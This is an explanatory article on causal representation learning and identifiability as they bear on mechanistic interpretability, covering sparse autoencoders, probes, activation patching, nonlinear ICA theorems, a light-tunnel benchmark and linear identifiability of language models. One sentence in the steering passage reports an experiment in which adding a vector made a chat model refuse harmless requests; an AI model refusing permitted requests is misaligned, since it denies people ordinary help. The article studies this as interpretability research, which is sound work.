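# Causal representation learning and identifiability in mechanistic interpretability

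## Background: features in trained networks and hidden causes in data

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter the internal parts of a trained neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. This work is largely experimental and currently mostly concerns language models. Causal representation learning (CRL) is the study of when researchers can recover the hidden causal variables that produced raw observations, such as images or text, and the relations between those variables. It is largely mathematical, with roots in statistics and causal inference, and until recently it had little to do with language models.

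Both fields face the problem that many different internal descriptions fit the same outward behaviour. Suppose that at some point in its computation a network represents a sentence by the two numbers (3, 1). One researcher reads this as 3 units of "past tense" along the direction (1, 0) plus 1 unit of "positive sentiment" along (0, 1). A second researcher picks the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) and finds 2 units of the first and 1 of the second, since 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1) is also (3, 1). The rest of the network receives the same two numbers either way, so the researchers can't use its output to choose between the readings. Xiangchen Song (2026) points out in *Understanding Language Models 1* that, in general, if x = WA, where W holds the directions and A the amounts, then x = (WR)(R⁻¹A) for any rotation R.

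Statisticians face the same problem when they model data. Moran and Aragam (2026) write in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that two models can generate identical data "despite their internal mechanisms being completely different". Such models lack identifiability, the property that every solution fitting the evidence and the assumptions agrees on the quantity of interest.

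### Reading a trained network

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and gives a score to every possible next token. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. If a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, then a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the function that layer l computes. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that researchers in this area often use, the activation passed from layer to layer has 2,304 numbers for each token.

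A single number, or neuron, often stands for more than one thing. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap (reviewed in Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). For example, three directions fit into a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Reading one picks up some interference from the other two, but this does little harm if only one property is present at a time.

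So researchers mostly look for directions instead of neurons. Here, a feature is a direction or subspace of activation space, or a coordinate learned from it, that someone proposes as a meaningful unit. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count four uses of the word in the interpretability literature (neurons, directions, dictionary elements and nodes of circuits). They settle on a purely geometric definition, so experiments have to determine whether a given subspace means anything. Working with directions also assumes that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features. Song treats this assumption as a useful approximation, since the variables that matter might lie along curves.

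The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for finding directions without deciding beforehand what they should mean. It is a separate network with two parts. The encoder φ turns an activation a into a much longer vector φ(a), and the decoder ψ turns that vector back into an approximation of a. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the long vector, weighted by λ, so training drives most entries to zero on any one input. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, and these directions make up the dictionary. Researchers hope that a given entry will be non-zero only on one kind of input, such as legal text or sentences in the past tense.

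If all four directions in the two-number example are scaled to length one, as is common in SAE training, the penalty for describing (3, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4 with the first pair of directions and about 4.2 with the diagonal pair. For the activation (2, 2), the penalty is 4 with the first pair and about 2.8 with the diagonal pair. Which pair training produces therefore depends on which activations are common in the data. Song regards sparsity as the constraint that singles out one coordinate system among the rotated alternatives. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, because several sparse solutions can have similar losses. SAEs remain in use regardless, and a June 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool".

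A probe is the supervised counterpart, a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label they choose. Given a few thousand sentences labelled positive or negative, logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b such that w·a + b is high on the positive ones. Good accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not show that the network uses it. Joshi and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Yanai Elazar and others found that how easily a probe extracts a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task.

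To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change something inside it. These experiments usually test a circuit, a subgraph of the network that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this to a few groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group, the "S-inhibition" heads, keeps later heads from attending to the repeated name.

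Activation patching tests a proposal like this by copying activations from one run of the network into another. If the sentence above is the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence with Mary giving the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt but overwrites one head's output with its value from the clean run. If the model answers "Mary" again, that head was sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies from the corrupted run into the clean one to find which components the behaviour needs. A common measure of the effect is the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

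The two procedures can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works. An experimenter who noised heads only one at a time would miss both.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting an S-inhibition head's output to zero and checking whether GPT-2 starts to answer "John". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also list versions that replace the output with its average, a random value, or the component's output on another input. Zeroing is the simplest choice and probably the riskiest. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a library for studying models that score other models' answers, cautions that zeroing puts the network into states outside its normal range. A drop in performance may therefore be due to the unusual state as much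 as to the missing component.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering a feature or by adding a vector v to the model's activations, h := h + αv, where α sets the strength. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a chat model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made the model refuse harmless requests too.

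### Recovering causes from data

CRL begins with a latent variable model, in which unobserved variables c generate the observed data x through a mixing function g:

x = g(c)

In one of Moran and Aragam's examples, x lists how active each gene is in a cell, and the latent variables are biological processes. Switching on a process changes the activity of the genes tied to it. In another, x is an image, and the latent variables include its content and style. The researcher sees only x and has to work back to c without knowing g.

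Calling the latent variables causal adds a second layer, a structural causal model. This is a set of assignments, one per variable,

Sᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes ("parents") of Sᵢ, and Uᵢ is random noise, independent across variables. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives a graph without loops. The sign := matters, because an assignment runs one way. Let rain depend only on its own noise, and let open umbrellas depend on rain plus some noise for people who forget theirs. Open umbrellas are then good evidence of rain. The do-operation, written do(umbrellas := closed), deletes the umbrellas' own assignment, puts a constant in its place and leaves every other assignment alone, so it rains exactly as often as before. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, use this example to separate seeing from doing.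 They call an intervention that fixes a value hard, and one that only alters a variable's function or noise soft. By that standard, patching a head's output is a hard intervention on a network, while steering, which adds to whatever the network has already computed, is nearer to a soft one.

Causal variables are useful partly because the relations between them tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the way altitude determines temperature should be about the same in both. If we instead model the distribution of temperature, and then altitude given temperature, both parts of the model differ between the countries.

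Most earlier work on causality took variables such as altitude, temperature and rain as given. Pixels and characters don't come with a list of causal variables, and intervening on a single pixel is rarely a meaningful experiment. The 2021 paper therefore set the new field the problem of "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations". In one of its examples, a finger moves and makes a cube fall. Many pixels change, but a good representation would register only two changes, one to the finger and one to the cube.

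The paper suggests that complete recovery is often too much to ask, and aims for variables that support causal statements relevant to some set of tasks. It also notes that infinitely many solutions fit passively collected data from a single unchanging source, so narrowing them down requires assumptions about the form of the model or data from several conditions. Genetics can supply such data through Perturb-Seq, in which biologists disable or activate chosen genes with CRISPR and then measure gene activity in each cell, producing one dataset per intervention.

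### Different starting points

An interpretability researcher can usually inspect every weight and activation in a network, trace the order of operations, and overwrite any number and rerun the computation. Few experimental sciences allow this much access. But the researcher doesn't start out knowing which meaningful variables the numbers encode, or how. For example, it is easy to set the 1,042nd number of an activation to zero, but nobody can set the tense to "past" before knowing which direction, if any, represents tense.

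A CRL researcher, by contrast, has samples of x, perhaps from several environments, but no mechanism to inspect, and so usually trains a new model from scratch in the hope that its latent variables will match the real ones. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish CRL, which learns a representation, from interpretability, which derives a simplified causal model of a large, already trained network. CRL also assumes that true latent variables exist, since otherwise there would be nothing to recover. Interpretability researchers can talk about features without making this assumption.

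Moran and Aragam favour building models to be interpretable from the start, partly because explanations made afterwards may misdescribe what the original model computes. Patching and ablation partly address this concern because they act on the computation itself. They help less with choosing coordinates. In the two-number example, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 1) to the activation will probably change the output, and neither result alone shows which of the two is the variable.

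Song summarizes the contrast as "circuits vs variables". Interpretability resembles causal discovery with the mechanism class known, because the transformer (the architecture of most language models) supplies the graph. CRL has to find the mechanisms while the variables themselves are still unknown. Song also matches terms across the fields: a feature corresponds to a causal variable, a circuit to a causal graph, and patching, ablation and steering to do-operations. Patching, ablation and steering are almost literally do-operations, but equating features with causal variables assumes a lot, because the two fields have yet to settle whether a direction found by an SAE should count as a causal variable. Joshi and colleagues also warn that architecture and training may make the network's learned variables differ from those behind the text, such as the writer's choice of tense and topic.

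*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), by Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Tübingen and Chicago, was an early attempt to join the fields. Groups at Mila in Montreal, Boston University and elsewhere soon took up the subject. Several of these researchers attended the fourth Bellairs Workshop on Causality, *Causality in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), held over a week in Barbados in February 2025. Joshi and colleagues thank the workshop for helping to connect the collaborators on their paper. Interest has since spread in the other direction too. Francesco Locatello, second author of the 2021 CRL paper, gave a conference talk in July 2026 titled *Mechanistic interpretability to interpret scientific data* (2026).

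## What identifiability means and which assumptions secure it

A statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write this condition for latent variable models as

p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for all x ⟹ θ = θ′

where θ covers both the mixing function g and the distribution of the latent variables c. Someone with unlimited data would know p(x) exactly, and under this condition could work back to a single g and a single distribution for c.

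Few useful models meet the strict condition that p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′, because swapping the labels of two latent variables changes θ but not the data distribution. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore replace equality of parameters with an equivalence relation, ~, and call a model identifiable up to ~ if p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′. A claim that a model is identifiable is incomplete unless it specifies ~, which determines which differences between parameters are ignored.

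Moran and Aragam give a method for finding ambiguities in a model's latents. For any invertible map m, the new latents c′ = m(c) and the new mixing function g′ = g∘m⁻¹ produce the same data as the originals, because g′(c′) = g(c) = x. The map m is an ambiguity if the model allows both g′ and the distribution of c′. Each assumption below rules out ambiguities by disallowing one or the other.

The idea also applies to single quantities. For Joshi and colleagues, an estimand (the exact quantity that would answer a study's question) is identifiable if it has the same value in every explanation that fits the evidence equally well. For example, if the evidence determines two latents only up to rotation about the origin, we can't know whether their values for some observation are 3 and 1, but the distance of that point from the origin is √10 in every explanation.

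### Equivalence classes

Let c contain the tense, sentiment and topic of a sentence, and let ĉ be a researcher's estimate of these latents.

| Identified up to | Relation of ĉ to c | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | ĉ = m(c) | Everything except the total information. Each entry of ĉ may be a curved function of tense, sentiment and topic together. |
| Affine map (linear if b = 0) | ĉ = Ac + b | Which directions are the variables. Each entry may be a weighted sum of all three. |
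| Blockwise map | ĉ_B = h_B(c_B) for each block B | The variables within a block. If tense and sentiment share a block, they may mix with each other but not with topic. |
| Elementwise map | ĉ_π(i) = hᵢ(cᵢ) | Order, sign and scale, where the scale may be curved. One entry depends on sentiment alone but could be its cube. |
| Permutation and scaling | ĉ = PDc | Order, sign and unit of measurement. |

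In the table, A is an invertible matrix, each h is an invertible function, π is a reordering, P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix. The rows run roughly from weak to strong, although affine and blockwise results aren't directly comparable, because an affine result rules out nonlinear distortion but lets all the variables mix, while a blockwise result allows nonlinear distortion but no mixing across blocks. Moran and Aragam use "disentanglement" to mean elementwise recovery up to order.

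Even the last row doesn't establish what the latents mean. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a dataset, usually has a well-defined answer, but Moran and Aragam point out that its components often have no clear interpretation. Someone still has to examine an estimated latent and recognise that it represents, for example, sentiment.

### Why a good fit leaves the latents open

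An autoencoder shows the problem in its simplest form. Let r be the encoder and q the decoder, with reconstruction error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Joshi and colleagues insert an invertible map a and its inverse between the two. The new encoder is a⁻¹∘r, the new decoder is q∘a, and

(q∘a)(a⁻¹(r(x))) = q(r(x))

so the error is identical for every input. The inserted map can be badly nonlinear. If r(x) = (3, 1) and a⁻¹ adds the square of the first number to the second, the new code is (3, 10), and the new decoder begins by subtracting the 9 again. With a flexible decoder, then, a perfect reconstruction score identifies the code only up to an arbitrary invertible map. A linear decoder, such as that of a sparse autoencoder, can absorb only linear maps.

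One might hope that requiring the latents to be independent would settle the matter. It doesn't for Gaussian variables. Let c₁ and c₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

c₁′ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2, c₂′ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var c₁ − Var c₂)/2 = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly Gaussian. The rotated pair therefore has the same distribution as the original. If the mixing function first undoes the rotation, the data also have the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two pairs.

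If we add a second environment with the same mixing function, where c₁ has variance 4 and c₂ still has variance 1, the rotated variables each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. They are no longer independent, so a model that requires independence in both environments rules them out. For a rotation by any angle φ, the covariance is 1.5·sin 2φ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, and those rotations only swap the variables or flip their signs. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated variables would have stayed independent, and the second environment would not have ruled out any rotation.

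The example covers only rotations. If g can be any smooth invertible function, many more maps are undetectable from the data, and they exist for every distribution. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed this in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent latents from a nonlinear mixture. Suppose we have two continuous observed variables, x₁ and x₂. We replace x₁ with its quantile, the fraction of cases with a lower value, and then replace x₂ with its quantile among cases with the same x₁. The second quantile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the first one is, so the two are independent. This works however thoroughly x₁ and x₂ mix the true latents, and starting from x₂ generally gives a different pair. Because independent components always exist, finding some is no evidence that they are the right ones.

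Locatello and colleagues proved a companion result in 2019 about methods said to learn disentangled representations without labels. For two or more independent latents whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve that distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method given only x therefore can't distinguish the original latents from the mixed ones.

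Both results concern independent latents, samples from one unchanging distribution, no side information, and an unrestricted mixing function. Khemakhem and colleagues extend them to any fixed distribution over the latents, again with a flexible mixing function. These results don't exclude recovery from several environments or with a restricted mixing function, though people sometimes cite them as if they ruled out unsupervised recovery in general. A training procedure might also happen to favour the right solution, but we couldn't tell this from how well the model fits the data.

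### Interventions, natural variation and restrictions

Joshi and colleagues sort the ways to make otherwise impossible identification possible into three groups, based on whether the identifying structure comes from interventional data, natural variation, or built-in restrictions on the model.

Interventions help because they change one latent mechanism and leave the others alone. Simon Buchholz and colleagues (2023) assume that the latents follow a linear structural causal model with Gaussian noise, and that the mixing function is injective (different latents always give different observations) and differentiable. They also require a dataset without interventions and, for every latent, a dataset in which an intervention on that latent alone cuts it off from its causes. Under these assumptions, they recover each latent elementwise, together with the causal graph, without knowing in advance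 which latent each intervention targets.

The argument uses the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Let c₁ be pure noise with variance 1, and let c₂ be c₁ plus independent noise of variance 1. The precision matrix then has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). An intervention that raises the variance of c₁ to 4 changes the rows to (1.25, −1) and (−1, 1). Only one entry changes, so the difference between the matrices has rank one. If the intervention instead removes the effect of c₁ on c₂ and leaves c₂ as noise of variance 1, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the difference has rank two. An invertible linear mixing changes the entries of these matrices but not the rank of their difference, so the researcher can tell from x alone which dataset came from intervening on a variable without causes. Repeating the step gives the causal order. Moran and Aragam explain that the same rank-one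 pattern lets Buchholz and colleagues identify a nonlinear g up to a linear map, after which the linear argument applies.

Chandler Squires and colleagues (2023) showed that, even with linear mixing, researchers cannot in general recover the causal graph without at least one intervention on each latent variable. If the interventions are soft, meaning they leave the arrows from a variable's causes in place, researchers can recover only which variables are ancestors of which, unless they also assume the graph is sparse.

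Natural variation requires no experimenter. In the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues, the researcher observes a second variable u alongside x, such as a time segment or a class label, and u changes the distribution of the latents but not the mixing function. The assumptions in words are:

- The mixing function is injective, and any noise added to x is independent of the latents and reasonably well behaved (Gaussian noise qualifies).
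- Given u, the latents are independent of one another.
- Given u, each latent follows an exponential-family distribution, such as a Gaussian, with k parameters that may depend on u.
- With n latents, there are at least nk + 1 values of u, and the parameters differ across them in enough independent ways.

These conditions identify the latents up to a linear map that acts after a fixed function is applied to each latent. If k is at least 2 and some smoothness conditions hold, only the order of the latents and an elementwise function of each remain undetermined. The theorem requires five contexts for two Gaussian latents whose means and variances both vary, and eleven for five such latents. Two environments were enough in the rotation example only because rotations were the only alternatives to rule out.

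If the latents are Gaussian and only their means vary, the linear ambiguity remains. In the rotation example, shifting the mean of c₁ to 3 gives two rotated variables that each have mean 2.12 and variance 1, with covariance 0, so they are still an acceptable independent pair. The second assumption is also restrictive, because it rules out direct causal arrows between the latents within a context, which CRL aims to recover.

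Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with five latents and 40 segments of 1,000 samples. They scored it by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each estimated latent with a true one and averages the absolute correlations. Their model scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement did much worse. A later correction to the paper withdraws the claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations, because its proof contained an error. Text is discrete, so applying the theorem to language requires something continuous, such as activations.

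The third source of identifiability is restricting the model. Linear ICA assumes that x = Bc and that the latents are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. These assumptions are enough to recover B up to permutation and scaling from a single dataset. For example, two independent uniform latents fill a square, which becomes a diamond after a 45-degree rotation. At a corner of the diamond, one coordinate is at its extreme and the other has to be at its midpoint, so the rotated variables are dependent and can't be the original latents.

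Kartik Ahuja and colleagues (2023) extend this geometric argument to some nonlinear mixtures. They assume that g is an injective polynomial and fit an autoencoder with a polynomial decoder, which reduces the ambiguity from arbitrary maps to affine ones. They then assume that every combination of latent values can occur, so that the latents fill a box. The only affine maps that send a box to a box are those that reorder, shift and rescale the axes, so only that ambiguity remains. The latents may be correlated, as long as no combination is impossible. If a link between latents rules out some combinations in the original data, an intervention that breaks the link can make the latents fill a box.

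Sparsity can restrict g in another way. Moran and others (2022) assume that each latent has at least two "anchor features", observed variables that depend on that latent alone. In the gene example, every biological process would need at least two genes that no other process affects. With further conditions on g and on how the latents covary, this assumption yields elementwise recovery without context labels. In a sparse dictionary, the latents' values are sparse, rather than g, so it needs separate theorems.

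Restrictions also explain why two results that seem to contradict each other are compatible. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that models with an unconditional distribution over the latents are unidentifiable. Bohdan Kivva and colleagues (2022) proved identifiability for such a model, with no u, but they require a piecewise linear g and a mixture of distinct Gaussian clusters.

Most theorems combine two or more of these sources. Their weakness is usually that the assumptions concern unobserved latents, so the data can seldom confirm them. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) criticize a well-known theorem for contrastive learning on these grounds, because its central condition on how the latents vary cannot be checked without the true latents.

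### Three problems that are easy to confuse with it

In causal inference, "identification" usually means that the available data determine the effect of one known variable on another, such as a drug's effect on blood pressure. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, activations at some layer of a language model predict refusal, but their effect on refusal is still unidentified because an earlier layer may influence both. Recovering latents is a separate problem, and solving it doesn't automatically identify such effects.

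Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, work out when an identified latent can replace the true variable in an estimate of an average treatment effect. It can if the variable is a confounder c, a common cause that the analyst has to hold fixed, because holding c³ fixed also holds c fixed. It can't in general if the variable is the treatment or the outcome. Suppose half of the treated subjects have outcome 0 and half have outcome 3, while all untreated subjects have outcome 2. The average effect is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. An elementwise-identified latent might be the cube of the outcome, which gives 13.5 − 8 = +5.5, an estimate with the wrong sign even though each latent has been separated perfectly.

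A related property is agreement between training runs, which Nelson and colleagues call "statistical identifiability". In their definition, two trained encoders f and f′ agree if ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε for some simple map h, such as a rotation, where ε is a tolerance. They reserve "structural identifiability" for recovery of some real latent variable behind the data. Moran and Aragam instead use "statistical identifiability" for recovering latents, as opposed to the causal graph.

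Agreement between training runs is easier to prove and measure than recovery of the real latents. Nelson and colleagues show that if a network's outputs are the same in every run, its internal representations nearly agree up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with a tolerance that depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances. Linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation. To show that a model recovers the real latents, they have to add an assumption about how the data arose. Agreement alone is not enough, because a method such as principal component analysis normally returns the same components on every run, whether or not they correspond to anything. Disagreement is more informative, because if two runs reach the best possible loss with different latents, those latents are not identifiable from that objective.

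Identifiability describes what could be recovered with infinite data and perfect optimisation. In the rotation example, where the variances are 4 and 1, about 15 samples from the second environment put the wrong pair's covariance of 1.5 two standard errors away from zero. If the variances were 1.1 and 1, the covariance would be 0.05 and the same test would need roughly 1,800 samples, even though both versions are identifiable. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues and its closest predecessor have no finite-sample guarantees, which leaves users without guidance on how much data to collect. Moran and Aragam list finite-sample rates, uncertainty and misspecified assumptions among the field's large gaps.

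### Tests on a physical system

Researchers have mostly tested CRL methods on synthetic data they generated to fit their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) consider this a conflict of interest in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*. They built their test around a light tunnel, a chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several sensors. The experimenter sets five inputs (the red, green and blue brightness and the two polariser angles), so the true latents are known. The images determine all five inputs, and an ordinary supervised network can recover them.

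They tried three methods from different families, and also ran each one on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

The method of Buchholz and colleagues used 60,000 images, 10,000 without interventions and 10,000 for an intervention on each input. It scored an MCC of 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones, where its causal graphs also varied widely between random starts. The main difference between the two datasets is noise. The implementation assumes that the latents determine the image exactly, but in the tunnel the light flickers and the sensors add errors, so a violated assumption seems to explain the poor results. Even the 0.89 is less impressive than it sounds, because two independent latents mixed in a ratio of two to one would also score 2/√5, or about 0.89.

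A multiview method, which looks for latents shared by different kinds of measurement, recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed on the polariser angles, even though the second measurement was a nearly perfect reading of the angle. Its encoder for the angle sensor worked, but its image encoder didn't recover the angles. CITRIS, a method for sequences with known intervention targets, failed on both real and simulated images. On average, its latents predicted little of the variance in the matching true inputs (R² of 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data). Gamella and colleagues couldn't tell whether these two methods' failures came from violated assumptions, poor optimisation or too little data.

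The researchers who ran the light-tunnel test acknowledge its limits. They chose the causal relations among the inputs, so the test checks only the assumptions about the mixing function against real physics. They also left out the step in CITRIS that selects among trained models, because it uses the true latents. Only failure is informative, since success in a light tunnel would give little reason to expect a method to work on cells or language.

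Gamella and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that the methods fail to recover the causal factors on a system that "satisfies the core assumptions of CRL". After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, they softened both phrases, writing instead that the methods fail to "consistently" recover the factors and that the system satisfies the "basic problem setup". They also corrected a statement about R².

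Theorists have criticized R² most directly. Yao and colleagues in Locatello's group, including the first author of the multiview method, argue that it measures predictability, not identifiability. If one latent causes another, a perfect estimate of the cause will also predict the effect. In their simulation, a good estimate of one latent had an R² of 0.75 and 0.80 with two others that it didn't contain. After they deliberately mixed those two into the estimate, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so the corrupted version looked cleaner. They propose testing whether the estimate still depends on each unwanted latent when the other latents are held fixed, and counting the results that differ from what the theory predicts. This score averaged 0.12 for the good estimate and 2 for the corrupted one, where 0 is ideal. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues find more generally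 that the usual metrics, including MCC and R², can produce both false positives and false negatives when their hidden assumptions fail.

The criticism is right about how to read high scores, but it does little to excuse the methods that failed in the tunnel. They failed mostly by scoring low where they should have scored high, and an estimate that can't predict a latent hasn't recovered it. Correlated inputs can't explain the CITRIS result either, because Gamella and colleagues computed its final scores on independently sampled inputs.

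Some results on real data are more encouraging, though they address narrower problems. Yao and colleagues applied their score to models that detect grooming in videos of ants from a randomised experiment on pathogen exposure. Among models with over 80 per cent accuracy, those with a perfect score gave less biased estimates of the treatment's effect. But these models learned from human labels of the behaviour, so they didn't have to discover the variable. Nelson and colleagues came closer to discovery by applying linear ICA to the internal representation of a large model trained on microscope images of cells. This separated biological differences from laboratory batch artefacts and improved the model's performance on new data.

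## Whether a language model's activations contain the latent variables of text

A researcher who looks for latent variables in a language model's activations could be looking for the variables that shaped the text or for the variables that the trained network computes with when it predicts each next token. If someone who is hungry and in a good mood writes a restaurant review in the past tense, the variables that shaped the text include tense, mood and hunger.

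The latent variables behind a text can differ from the variables in a model's activations. If a writer's hunger leaves no trace in the words, the model can't have learned it. Some writers avoid contractions because they are being formal, and others because they learned English from textbooks. If both groups continue in the same way, one variable predicts the next token as well as two, and the model may merge them. A model also needs distinctions that no writer makes, such as whether the last token was a whole word or only the first piece of a longer one.

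Joshi and colleagues trace some of the confusion to two meanings of "feature". Interpretability researchers usually mean any meaningful information they can extract from activations, wherever it came from. In CRL, the counterpart is a latent factor that generated the data and existed before anyone looked for it. On their account, a trained network contains its own implicit model of how text is generated, which omits some factors and represents others more coarsely. An accurate description of that implicit model could therefore still be wrong about how the text was actually generated.

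Probes make it easy to mistake one meaning for the other. A linear probe can predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, with over 97 per cent accuracy. But Joshi and colleagues point out that probes of similar capacity also score well on random labels.

Some theory does connect the two sets of variables. It begins by comparing networks with each other.

### Networks that make the same predictions

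Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models whose last step has the form

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The vector f(x) is the activation just before the final linear layer, and g(y) is a learned vector for each token. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form, as do many image classifiers. For any two tokens, the sum in the denominator cancels when we take the ratio of their probabilities, so

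log p(y_A | x) − log p(y_B | x) = (g(y_A) − g(y_B))·f(x)

Now suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The right-hand sides must then agree for every text. If the activations have M entries, we can choose M pairs of tokens and put their difference vectors into the columns of two matrices, L for one model and L′ for the other:

L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x) = Af(x)

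Because the matrix A doesn't depend on x, the same linear map turns one model's activations into the other's for every input, no matter how differently the two networks compute them.

The derivation inverts L and L′, which requires M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. This requirement is called the diversity condition, and it needs at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has activations with 768 entries and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum of 769. Roeder and colleagues also argue that random initialisation makes linear dependence among the difference vectors practically impossible.

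Outputs alone can't improve on this result. With the activation (3, 1) from the earlier example and token vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the log-odds of the second and third tokens against the first are 3 and 1. A network with activation (2, 1) and token vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives the same log-odds, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Training could have produced either network, whereas in the earlier example two researchers were choosing between coordinates for a single network.

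Roeder and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by running about 2,000 sentences through its four released sizes. They compared the activations using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of activations correlate as strongly as possible. The last layers of the four models matched much better than three earlier layers did. The models differ in size and in their predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but the pattern is what we would expect from it. The result is less encouraging for interpretability, where much of the work concerns middle layers that the theorem doesn't cover.

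Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models' activations be the same size. Without diversity, part of the activation may have no effect on the output. For example, if every token vector has a zero as its third entry, the third entry of f(x) can be any function of the text without changing the probabilities. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models share a next-token distribution exactly when a linear map connects the parts of their representations that do affect the output. A probe could find a property in the part that has no effect, and another model with identical behaviour might lack that property.

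Marconato and colleagues show that some linear properties hold either in all models with a given distribution or in none. Suppose we append the query "Is the text written in English?" to a passage, and the relevant part of the activation after the query is an affine function of the activation before it. A linear probe on the activation before the query can then reproduce the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". If this affine relation holds in one model, within the part of the activation that affects the output, it holds in every model with the same distribution. The proof doesn't assume that text has latent variables, and Marconato and colleagues note that such properties could in principle hold for nonsense strings too. Finding the same linear structure in several models is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the models have recovered the causes of text.

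Two separately trained models never have exactly the same distribution, and having nearly the same distribution guarantees much less about their activations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between models' distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log-ratio of probabilities that is closely tied to the usual training loss. They proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear map even approximately turns one model's activations into the other's. In their construction, both models are almost certain of the same label for every input but arrange the labels differently in space. For example, one might place cats next to dogs and the other might place them next to lorries.

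This works because unlikely labels add very little to the KL divergence. If one model gives a label a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other gives it 1 in 100 million, the divergence grows by less than 0.001. But the label's log-odds differ by 9.2 between the models, and the derivation of the linear map depends entirely on log-odds.

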